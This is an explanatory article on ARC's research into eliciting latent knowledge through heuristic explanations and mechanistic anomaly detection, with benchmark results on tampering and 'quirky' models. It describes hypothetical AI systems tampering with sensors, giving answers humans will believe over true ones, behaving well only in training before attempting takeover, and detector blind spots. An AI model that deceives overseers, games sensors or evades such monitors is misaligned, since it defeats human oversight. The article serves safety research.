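# Heuristic explanations of neural networks as a route to latent knowledge

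## What is latent knowledge, and why is it hard to train a model to report it?

Latent knowledge is information that a machine-learning model uses internally but that does not appear in its outputs. For example, a model that predicts video may compute the positions and velocities of objects in a scene because it needs them to draw the next frame, but output only pixels. This example comes from the abstract of a talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, which Gerlach posted. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such information truthfully, even where people cannot check the answer. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. A system that makes plans may find some whose results look good to the people judging them but are harmful, and its internal computation may contain the information needed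 to distinguish these plans from harmless ones.

Since late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, has tried to access latent knowledge through heuristic explanations. These are arguments in a formal language, weaker than mathematical proofs, for why a particular network gives the outputs it does. ARC's researchers hope to use an explanation of a network's ordinary predictions to recognise a prediction that arises in some other way. ARC had earlier tried to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) by training models to answer questions, and the ways those attempts failed explain much of its later research.

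Christiano founded ARC in 2021 (Leo and Pablo, 2021), after running the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. ARC also incubated an evaluations team, ARC Evals, which is now a separate organisation called METR (METR, *Paul Christiano*). ARC kept to alignment research, and Christiano announced his return as its executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026).

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a given input. The loss measures how far the outputs fall short of what the trainers wanted, and the usual training method, gradient descent, changes the weights in many small steps that tend to lower it. The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their relative frequencies,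 from which the training examples come. A low loss on that distribution does not determine how the network computes its outputs or what it will do with other kinds of input.

### The vault and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's actuators, which are too numerous and intricate for a person to operate. The system's central component is a predictor, a network that takes the vault's camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks for an action sequence whose predicted footage would earn approval.

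The search selects action sequences by how the footage looks. A sequence that keeps thieves out produces images of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. If the plan is too complicated to follow step by step, the human judge cannot tell these cases apart. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think them sensible, but they do not want safety to depend on them. A capable enough planner might defeat every camera, and the owner would be adding sensors to guard against the security system itself. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, described an extreme case in an interview with Filan (2023). He imagined an AI that had killed almost everyone and hacked all the cameras and heartbeat monitors, so that a lone survivor with access to every sensor ever made could not tell that the others were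 dead.

The predictor, unlike the human judge, has to forecast what the camera will show. If a robber takes the diamond, the camera will show an empty pedestal unless the robber has also rigged it to show a diamond. The predictor can forecast both cases correctly only if its computation somehow reflects the rigging. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues hold that the predictor "knows" about the tampering.

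They don't define knowledge formally. They rely on three informal signs that a network knows the answer to a question: the question is about something concrete in the world, some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks that thing, and the tracking helps produce the low loss. They also consider only clear cases. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it, but if someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years, it is unclear whether the diamond has been stolen, and a solution to ELK need not settle that. This lets them work on the problem without first deciding what knowledge is, though it leaves open which cases count as clear.

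### Two reporters with the same loss

An obvious remedy is to ask the predictor. Christiano and colleagues attach a second output to it, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They would train the reporter on easy scenarios, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for human observers to label confidently. They would then use it on plans that nobody can follow, hoping that it will still answer honestly. They think this is plausible but have no argument that it must happen.

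To see how it could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The net can be used to compute the probabilities of unseen variables given the seen ones. The predictor's net may differ from the human's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". One possible reporter, which they call the direct translator, could find the diamond among the predictor's variables and give the human term for its location. Another, which they call the human simulator, could ignore almost everything the predictor has computed and answer with what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage alone.

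Labels cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Let z stand for the predictor's activations and o for the footage and actions, which are all the human labeller sees. The direct translator computes a function T(z). The human simulator computes H(o), where H is the way the person draws conclusions. The training labels are also H(o), because a person wrote them. On scenarios easy enough that people are always right, T(z) = H(o) for every example, so both reporters have the same loss and the labels do not steer gradient descent towards either one. If the labeller makes careless mistakes, the simulator copies them and the translator does not, so the translator has the higher loss.

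The two reporters give different answers when the footage would fool a person. People cannot write correct labels for those cases, and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, from Astral Codex Ten, gives a lay version in which a questioner asks a language model for a superintelligent insight. The model replies that all problems are the fault of the questioner's outgroup, because that is the answer the questioner was most likely to believe.

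A human simulator could score well on human labels, but that doesn't mean training would produce one.

### Looking for a story in which the method fails

Christiano and colleagues treat that possibility as enough to reject the simple training scheme, and they apply the same standard throughout. They describe their method as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how the humans answer questions. The builder then says which reporter should result in that situation, and the breaker looks for a bad reporter that training could produce instead. If the builder cannot find a flaw in the breaker's story, the strategy is rejected. The story can be improbable, but it must be possible, and the reporter's answer in it must be plainly wrong. A solution must also use only a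 little more computation than training the AI system without it.

Such strictness comes from the fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability will break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that researchers who work this way can discard most algorithms on paper without implementing them, but may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. A counterexample is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with an actual network. If Christiano and colleagues faced a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters by many different methods, including ones they had "refuted", and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter flagged possible tampering.

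### Proposals and counterexamples

One family of proposals tries to get better labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 90 and 17 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers in training, while the translator gives right ones. The breaker responds with a better simulator, which draws the best conclusions available to anyone with human concepts and so checks for all hundred weaknesses. This simulator matches the operator's labels, but it still fails when the AI later corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that humans have no concept of.

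AI assistants could extend human understanding by doing science on people's behalf, and the labels would then cover more. But gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less compute than any process that has to make each step intelligible to humans. Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might well take much more compute to train. With a fixed amount of compute, then, the predictor may always have knowledge that its overseers lack.

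One could try to select against the simulator by penalising a reporter's complexity as well as its errors. The simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person thinks, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones. The reporter r would be trained to minimise L(r) + λC(r), where L is the loss on the labels, C measures complexity and λ sets how much complexity matters. Both reporters have the same L, so the simpler one has the lower total. For a small predictor, that may well be the translator. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, which stays the same size. If successive predictors represent the room as rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, the rule for finding a person in those variables gets longer each time, with no obvious limit, so past some point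 the penalty selects the simulator.

A penalty on computation time is harder to counter. The simulator must reason through a whole human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. The counterexample, in which the penalty favors the simulator, requires that the reasoning problems in the training data be fairly easy by human standards, so that the simulator's computation stays constant, and that the predictor be huge. With 10¹³ variables to consult, even a small operation on each takes more computation than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues do not regard this counterexample as decisive, and they leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of hard training problems might give the translator a lasting advantage.

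A subtler proposal is to penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while the simulator seems to need the finished footage, since a clue may turn up later, such as a fake screen tearing in front of the camera. The breaker responds with a careful robber who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is still uncertain whether a theft will take place, but already certain that no human will believe in one. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are certain to think so therefore finishes earlier than the honest one.

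Humans can also ask the reporter about many scenarios and compare its answers. If two scenarios are nearly identical, but the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, its answers are suspicious. But a bad reporter might learn to pass every consistency check humans can apply. The effort needed to pass these checks depends mostly on the human model, so with a large enough predictor, passing them could again take less effort than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight.

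They said they had no solution that survived the worst case and no proof that the problem was insoluble. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent. ARC also invited outsiders to try, through a prize contest. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that in the first round it assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one strategy from the contest, which was to train a reporter whose internal workings are of no use for predicting what humans will believe.

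### From better reporters to reasons

ARC eventually followed an idea from an appendix to the 2021 report. Even if both reporters pass every consistency check, they may pass for different reasons. People expect, for instance, that a diamond in the room at minute ten will probably still be there at minute eleven. The direct translator's answers show this pattern because the predictor's picture of the world has it. In the simplest case, one neuron represents the diamond being there at minute ten, another represents it being there at minute eleven, and a large weight connects them. The simulator's answers show the same pattern because the simulator searches for a story that a human would find coherent. Anyone who could trace why the answers were consistent could tell the two reporters apart without knowing the truth in a single hard case. Christiano and colleagues were more excited about this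 than about any other approach, but admitted that they could not say what a "reason" was.

Over the following year ARC moved almost all of its work to that approach, as Christiano explained in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). The earlier proposals all selected a second network to put the predictor's knowledge into human terms, whereas the new plan, called mechanistic anomaly detection, starts from the predictor alone. Researchers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, explain from the weights why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases, and check whether the same explanation covers each new forecast. No reporter has to learn from human labels, so the choice between a translator and a simulator does not arise. However, the plan needs a set of examples that is free, or very nearly free,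 of tampering.

Christiano also gave a practical argument. The models of 2022 did not provide hard instances of ELK, because they had no important knowledge that people could not get for themselves. But they produced the same output by different mechanisms, and researchers could test whether a method distinguished those mechanisms.

The plan also needs a definition of what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour. In November 2022 ARC had no adequate definition, and about a third of its research went into developing one. Finding the explanations looked even harder, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that it would be impossible, by this plan or any other.

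## How could an explanation of normal predictions expose tampered sensors?

In the interview with Filan, Mark Xu illustrated ordinary anomaly detection with a factory that measures every widget and sets aside any that lie several standard deviations from the average. The factory can find bad widgets this way without knowing in advance what is wrong with them. The method fails on the vault because a plan that corrupts every camera produces footage in which nothing measurable is unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) instead examines how a network produced an output, and flags the output if its mechanism differs from the one that explains normal outputs. MAD can therefore flag an output even when the input looks ordinary, and can pass an odd input that the network handles in the usual way.

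In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano states the problem in general terms. Let f be a function that runs the network on an input x and measures some property of the output, such as whether the predicted footage shows a diamond. Let D be a set of trusted inputs and E[f] the average of f over D. Given a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain why f varies on D, and how much comes from new ones.

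### The vault with a real diamond and with a rigged camera

In the trusted cases, where the diamond really is in the vault, the predictor outputs millions of pixels that form images of a diamond, consistent across several camera angles and from one frame to the next. Random pixels would almost never do this, so there should be an explanation for the pattern.

Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation, written π, that refers only to the predictor's weights and the properties of its inputs. He sets aside what he calls the teleological explanation, which is that training made the predictor match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. The weights alone determine what the network computes, so it should be possible to explain its behaviour without mentioning training. If the predictor treats objects as basic, π might be short: one of the objects is a diamond, and objects keep their properties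 over time. If the predictor simulates physics, π would involve photons reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

Suppose the predictor receives a new plan under which the doors stay locked and nobody enters. It computes that the atoms stay in place, that light reflects off them and that the cameras record the light. Every step of π holds, so π accounts for the predicted image of the diamond. Under another plan, a robber takes the diamond while a device feeds the cameras a false picture. The predicted pixels are the same, but the predictor has to compute them from what the false feed will show. In this case π does not account for the prediction, because its step in which the cameras capture light from a stable arrangement of atoms does not hold.

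The same reasoning covers a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays constant because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light the same way. Even an atom-for-atom copy would not satisfy π. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but the swap is a very large disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement.

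### Testing whether the explanation applies

The explanation of a real network's behaviour would consist of many mechanisms, some of which might be bad. For example, tampering may have a small probability on the training distribution even if no training example contains it. The best π would then include tampering, so checking whether π as a whole covers the new input would not be enough. Christiano's test is whether a smaller explanation, made from parts of π, covers almost all the trusted behaviour but fails on the new input.

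In the simplest version, N separate mechanisms can each put a diamond in the predicted footage, and no two of them act at once. Mechanism k produces a diamond with probability pₖ on the trusted distribution, so the total probability of a diamond is P = p₁ + … + p_N. The researchers don't know which mechanisms are bad, but if they prepared the trusted cases carefully, they can be confident that the bad ones contribute less than a small fraction ε of P. Any set of mechanisms whose probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)P could be the complete set of good ones, and Christiano calls such a set "plausibly good". The test finds the plausibly good set that explains the smallest share of the new prediction, and flags the prediction if that share is low.

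Suppose an undisturbed diamond accounts for 99.999 per cent of P, camera tampering accounts for 0.001 per cent, and the researchers set ε at 0.01 per cent. A new plan that leaves the diamond undisturbed passes, because every plausibly good set includes that mechanism. Without it, only 0.001 per cent of P would remain. A plan that rigs the camera fails, because the set containing only the undisturbed diamond is still plausibly good but explains none of the new footage. The researchers don't have to identify which mechanism is the tampering to apply this test.

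Real explanations will not divide so neatly into separate terms. Christiano's general proposal lets a sub-explanation keep some of the mechanisms in π and ignore others, provided that it still accounts for 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour. The choice of mechanisms has to resemble picking terms out of a sum. If any rule for accepting and rejecting cases counted as a sub-explanation, some rule would accept every trusted case and reject only the new one, so the test would flag every new case. Some false alarms remain even with this restriction. If ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally important kinds of object permanence produce the normal footage, the test cannot distinguish any one of them from tampering. Christiano thought such errors could be managed, for instance by making ε smaller.

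In *Heuristic Arguments*, a short talk on ARC's work, Eric Neyman describes a version based on features, which are quantities computed from the activations, such as the product of three of them. Researchers would look for features that explain why the model earns high reward on the trusted inputs, then predict its reward on the new input from those features alone. If the prediction is lower than the actual reward, the model has done well for some other reason. Neyman prefers this to looking for unusual activations directly, because a direct search would give every direction in the activations equal weight, even though some affect the output far more than others.

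In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Charlie Steiner worried that the scheme needs a second AI to inspect the first, and perhaps a third to inspect the second. Christiano replied that it needs only two searches, one for an explanation and one for a sub-explanation that fails on the new input. In both searches, a proposed answer is easy to check even if it is hard to find. This helps when a search succeeds, but if the second search finds nothing, such a sub-explanation may still exist.

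### A model that behaves well only in training

Christiano hopes that the same test would catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because people are training or watching it, while it pursues something else. Filan described to Xu an AI system that checks the date before each decision, behaves well until day 50, and then tries to take over. If training covers only the first 40 days, the system behaves perfectly throughout training. Xu pointed out that any explanation of this good behaviour has to account for the check, so it must include the assumption that the date is always before day 50. That assumption is false on day 50, so the detector can flag the decision without working out what the system is about to do.

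Christiano gives the example of a video predictor whose real aim is to increase the number of paperclips. During training it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so it always decides to answer honestly, and its answers vary only with its beliefs about the videos. A sub-explanation can therefore replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for all the trusted answers. After deployment, the predictor gives a false answer to help a robot rebellion. This sub-explanation does not account for that answer, so the test flags it. The operators could then shut the system down and retrain it on the case. This would not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people could not judge the case after the alarm.

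Xu thinks the problem is easier when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If a million trusted samples contain no betrayal, the detector can flag every mechanism that is missing from them. Xu estimates that this would cause a false alarm about once in a million inputs, since any more common mechanism would probably have appeared already. People could inspect each alarm and add harmless mechanisms to a permitted list. The estimate is sound for a single mechanism, but a model with many rare mechanisms could cause false alarms much more often.

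### What the model has to know

For MAD to solve ELK, the test must catch every case where the model knows about the tampering. Christiano stated the assumption behind this in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post. He claims that if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour on the training set also applies to the current input, then "the model doesn't know ...".

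Ramana Kumar objected that nothing could refute this. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation of its forecast still applies, but Christiano seemed to be defining knowledge so that this could never happen, and so to be solving ELK by definition. Christiano replied that one could look for a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms although no heuristic argument separates them. One could also avoid the word "know" and ask whether training could ever produce a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors, even though no heuristic argument distinguishes this from normal behaviour. A finished method could also be tested on known cases of tampering. Any of these tests could show that the approach is wrong, but they all depend on a definition of explanation, and in 2026 ARC still had no mathematically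 well-defined conjecture for anomaly detection.

Kumar also described how the claim might fail. Because π describes circuits in the network and not diamonds, some group of circuits might act like object permanence on the trusted inputs without representing it. On a new input, the same circuits might predict a stable diamond when something else had happened. Christiano could not see how to make this concrete. He wanted to know what would happen in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed, and which circuit would produce the prediction both then and in normal cases. If the predictor had merely made a mistake, further training could correct it.

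A different danger is that two mechanisms are distinct but no efficient procedure can distinguish them. The best example in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is the Fermat test for whether n is prime, which picks a random whole number a below n and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, through a series of coincidences. Someone who had only this test might use it to define "prime", then search for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes. The search might well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that make the sensors show a diamond might return one that tampers with the sensors, and the predictor could not distinguish it from a plan that leaves a real diamond in place.

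Better tests for primes exist, though mathematicians lacked them until the 1970s. Every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that Christiano knew of had an efficient test to tell them apart. Even so, he guessed there was only about a 20 per cent chance that a formal statement that different mechanisms can always be distinguished could be both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. Without such a statement, MAD alone could not solve the problem. He thought any other method meant to work at every level of ability would then also have to use some further property of tampering. For example, developers might make sensors so robust that deceiving them is harder than doing the task.

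### Harmless novelty

A diamond can also be safe for a reason absent from training. If the trusted cases contain no robberies and the AI later stops a robber with a clever new defence, the test may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. Christiano acknowledged this problem in the original post. The commenter Vaniver thought important cases would typically be like this, since a drug for a cancer that nobody has cured cannot work "for the normal reason". Christiano replied that the patient can remain healthy for a new reason, as long as they appear on camera for the normal one.

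To separate these, Christiano and Xu use two sensors. In the version Xu gave Filan, they are a camera and a scale, and a diamond is present in half the training cases. Each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the reports were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in a quarter of cases, but they do so in half, because the diamond's presence is a common cause of both reports. The amended test again considers sub-explanations that account for almost all the trusted cases in which both sensors report a diamond. It checks whether any of them can also account for each report separately on the new input without accounting for the two together.

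Suppose a robber comes for the first time, and the AI can pull five levers at a dollar each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth makes the camera report a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale report one. The cheapest plan is to pull levers four and five. A sub-explanation of that plan's result can include the effect of each lever but leave out the possibility of two false reports at once, because that was too rare in training to matter. It then accounts for each report separately but not for both occurring together, so the test rejects the plan. If the AI builds the wall instead, the sub-explanation has to include the wall to account for either report. It also has to include the link from the diamond to both sensors, because the trusted cases depend on it. Together, these steps account for both reports occurring at once, so the plan passes.

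Xu admitted that it sounds absurd to explain two reports but not their conjunction. The approach can work only if explanations are allowed to leave out even obvious consequences of their own steps. In 2022 Christiano thought the approach was plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but put it aside until ARC knew more about how explanations would work. Xu also expected that a system trained with five cameras would ignore a sixth until people supplied new trusted cases that included it, which complicates the use of better sensors.

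David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is more pessimistic. His series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections, includes a post on anomaly detection. In one example, a robber sends nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own nanobots to shoot them down. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could include this in the usual reason for a safe diamond and still exclude tampering. Others at ARC expected false alarms mainly in outlandish cases like this one, while he expected them whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar drill. He added that the disagreement was hard even to define without a working algorithm. An ARC researcher who replied to the series named false alarms among the most serious objections.

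According to Matolcsi, ARC's later proposal relied on the contradictory evidence that half-finished tampering leaves. Deleting half the steps of an honest defence may leave the cameras showing an empty pedestal, but they will agree with one another. If the plan was to rig the cameras, deleting half its steps may leave one camera showing a diamond while another does not. Matolcsi thought this clever but saw several gaps. If an AI hired people to rig the cameras, deleting some of its own actions might prevent the tampering and so leave no contradiction. One could delete parts of the explanation instead, but he did not know how removing a fact such as the constancy of gravity would change the predicted picture. The proposal could also wrongly flag an honest AI that was protecting the cameras from a robber, because deleting half of its actions would leave half the cameras rigged, and ARC had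 no solution to this.

ARC often avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly by studying an easier problem, which Jacob Hilton calls safe distillation in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. It requires a formal specification of the knowledge to elicit. In Matolcsi's account, a slow, trusted model provides the specification. An anomaly is any case where a faster, untrusted model gives a different answer, and the detector must find it without taking the time to run the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that having the slow model helps. A chess network and an exhaustive search through all possible games may often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

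### Betrayal for the usual reason

Vikrant Varma, another commenter on Christiano's post, suggested that deceptive reasoning might already be behind the model's good behaviour on the trusted set, in which case π would include it. Christiano answered that a sub-explanation could still replace the decision to be honest with a constant, as with the paperclip predictor. Matolcsi remains unsure. He thinks a scheming model always takes whatever action currently helps it gain power, so it behaves well in training and betrays later for the same reason. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training, which would make the betrayal less novel.

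Whether the betrayal stands out depends largely on how finely the explanation describes the computation. A coarse explanation, in which the model does whatever serves its goal, also covers the betrayal. A finer one includes the step that honesty serves the goal, which was true throughout training, and the betrayal doesn't fit it. Christiano's test needs only one sub-explanation of this finer kind. But at that level of detail, an unfamiliar drill may also look like a new mechanism, which can cause the false alarms that worry Matolcsi.

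The same difficulty arises when familiar parts appear in a new combination. Xu expects a network that has learned to add to pass the test on larger numbers than it has seen before, because it uses the same algorithm. Xu expects the simultaneous false reports from the camera and the scale to fail, although each kind of error occurred separately in training, because Xu treats their coincidence as a separate mechanism. Assuming that the two errors never coincide makes predictions on the training set worse by perhaps one part in a thousand, but it makes the prediction for the new case completely wrong. Xu takes such a mismatch as grounds for suspicion. However, this calculation doesn't distinguish harmful combinations from useful ones, and a capable system will often combine its skills in ways that were rare in training.

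An explanation could also hide deception by assuming that the model behaves well. In 2025 ARC expected to treat some facts about a network's computation as given, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, and it might have inadvertently included "the model tells the truth" among them. A 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, evidently by Christiano, rejects that approach. ARC now wants to explain everything the network computes and to take only facts about the input data as given, preferring the simplest ones. Stating that the model always behaves well takes about as much information as describing the model, so it is not a simple fact about the data. The reply concedes that this makes the overall plan look much more ambitious.

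This method assumes that the AI does not misbehave in any of the trusted cases. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect a diverse enough set of such cases. Xu suggested starting from a network with random weights, which could not rig a camera, and checking at later stages of training whether the diamond still appears for the same reason. He told Filan that he did not quite know how this would work and that the whole approach would most likely yield nothing.

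## Do existing anomaly detectors catch answers given for the wrong reasons?

ARC wants to define what a mechanism is before building a detector. Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels (2024) proposed starting with examples instead. Researchers would collect cases in which a network clearly produces some outputs in an unusual way, try simple detectors on them, and add harder cases as the detectors improve. Each case has a network, a set of trusted inputs, and a set of untrusted inputs that the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. Some detectors can use the untrusted inputs in advance, but without labels showing which are anomalous.

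Jenner and colleagues expect that good interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts do, would solve such tasks. A researcher who had traced which parts produce the normal outputs would notice an output that depended on other parts. The researcher wouldn't need to know what any part represents, so an automatic detector might spot such outputs without human understanding. The tasks are easy to score, because whoever builds one knows which inputs are anomalous. Many can come from work on backdoors, which are behaviours placed in a model that appear only when the input contains a hidden trigger. If ARC's theory ever yields a practical algorithm, researchers could compare it with simple detectors on the same tasks.

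The drawback is that researchers have to rely on intuition to decide what counts as an anomalous mechanism. Jenner and colleagues also concede that tasks with known answers may not represent real cases well, and that it may be hard to tell whether they do.

### The vault as a benchmark

One existing set of tasks comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), which turns the story of the diamond in the vault into short Python programs. In each program, the vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and three measurements then check the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A small language model learns to predict these measurements. In one tampered example, the robber takes the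 diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and the protector has overwritten the functions that report shine and description, so all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone.

The trusted programs use only 29 action templates, none of which can lead to tampering, and the untrusted programs add 76 more. The task is to separate programs that really keep the diamond from those that only produce positive measurements. One technique trains a classifier to recognise programs whose measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that tampering partly failed. ARC's later proposal, as Matolcsi describes it, relied on the same clue. Another technique trains a classifier to distinguish trusted positive cases from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.

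Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault, but none matched a classifier trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues also built datasets of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditor, texts edited according to rules, and programs that may pass their tests without being correct. Some techniques helped with the stories and the edited texts, but fell well short of the classifier trained on true answers. The simple baselines did better than the more elaborate techniques on the programs. Roger and colleagues considered the vault their least realistic dataset, so the success there is weak evidence about real tampering.

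### Distance from normal activations

A more general detector treats the activations in one layer of a network as the coordinates of a point. From the trusted inputs it computes the mean point μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. These define a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The detector scores a new point x by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

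d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The factor Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the trusted points vary a lot.

Suppose a layer has two activations, with trusted averages of 5 and 3. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. If a new point differs from the averages by a and b, the formula becomes d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²)/0.36. At (7, 5), both activations are 2 above average, so d² = 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.4 and d ≈ 2.1. At (6, 2), the first is 1 above average and the second is 1 below, so d² = 3.6/0.36 = 10 and d ≈ 3.2. The point (6, 2) gets the higher score because its activations moved in opposite directions, even though neither is unusual by itself and the point is half as far from the mean as (7, 5) in ordinary distance.

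The score takes no account of how the network uses its activations, which was Neyman's objection to looking for unusual activations directly.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random anomalous input higher than a random normal one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Because AUROC involves no threshold for raising an alarm, a detector with a high AUROC may still raise many false alarms when anomalies are rare.

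### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

The most thorough tests of such detectors use models that answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and trained models to answer correctly if the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

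The models often still represented the correct answer when they gave Bob's, which is a small, artificial case of latent knowledge. Mallen and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best kind of probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tests anomaly detection on models finetuned to answer correctly when "Alice" is in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" is. It fits a Gaussian to the outputs of linear probes on Alice's easy questions, then tries to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The shift from easy to hard imitates overseers who can check only simple cases. The average AUROC was 0.95, but a detector could have achieved this by checking whether the word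 "Alice" was missing.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for faulty ones. The trusted questions used four of the "Alice-like" names, and the test questions used twelve other names of each kind. The change made detection harder on most tasks. Johnston and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks covered arithmetic, city populations and hemispheres, text sentiment, science questions (SciQ) and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

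They tried many features besides raw activations. Attribution features were the most mechanistic. For each attention head, a component that moves information between words, these features estimate how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. They also tried several ways of scoring the features. The table gives AUROC for the local outlier factor, a score that is high when a point lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours.

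| Task | Activations, Mistral | Activations, Llama | Attribution, Mistral | Attribution, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.909 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.583 | 0.853 | 0.537 |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.957 | 0.553 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.432 | 0.659 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.642 | 0.410 |

No detector worked on every task and model. Averaged over tasks, Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Quantum entropy, a method that finds directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted ones, scored 0.94 and 0.79. However, it needs a batch of test inputs, so it would be little use for stopping a catastrophic action the first time it occurs.

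Some of the low scores are due to the dataset or the model rather than the detectors. In SciQ, the answer was "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard test questions. The normal test questions therefore also looked unlike the trusted ones, which is a simple case of the harmless novelty problem. On SciQ, NLI and the hemisphere task, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did badly there.

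The high scores also have more than one possible explanation. The detectors did about as well on questions where both rules give the same answer as on questions where the answers differ. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, for example, scored 0.83 on the first kind and 0.79 on the second. The detectors may be picking up a difference in the reasons behind the answers, as mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do. But they may instead be responding to the model's representation of which group a name belongs to, whether or not it affects the answer.

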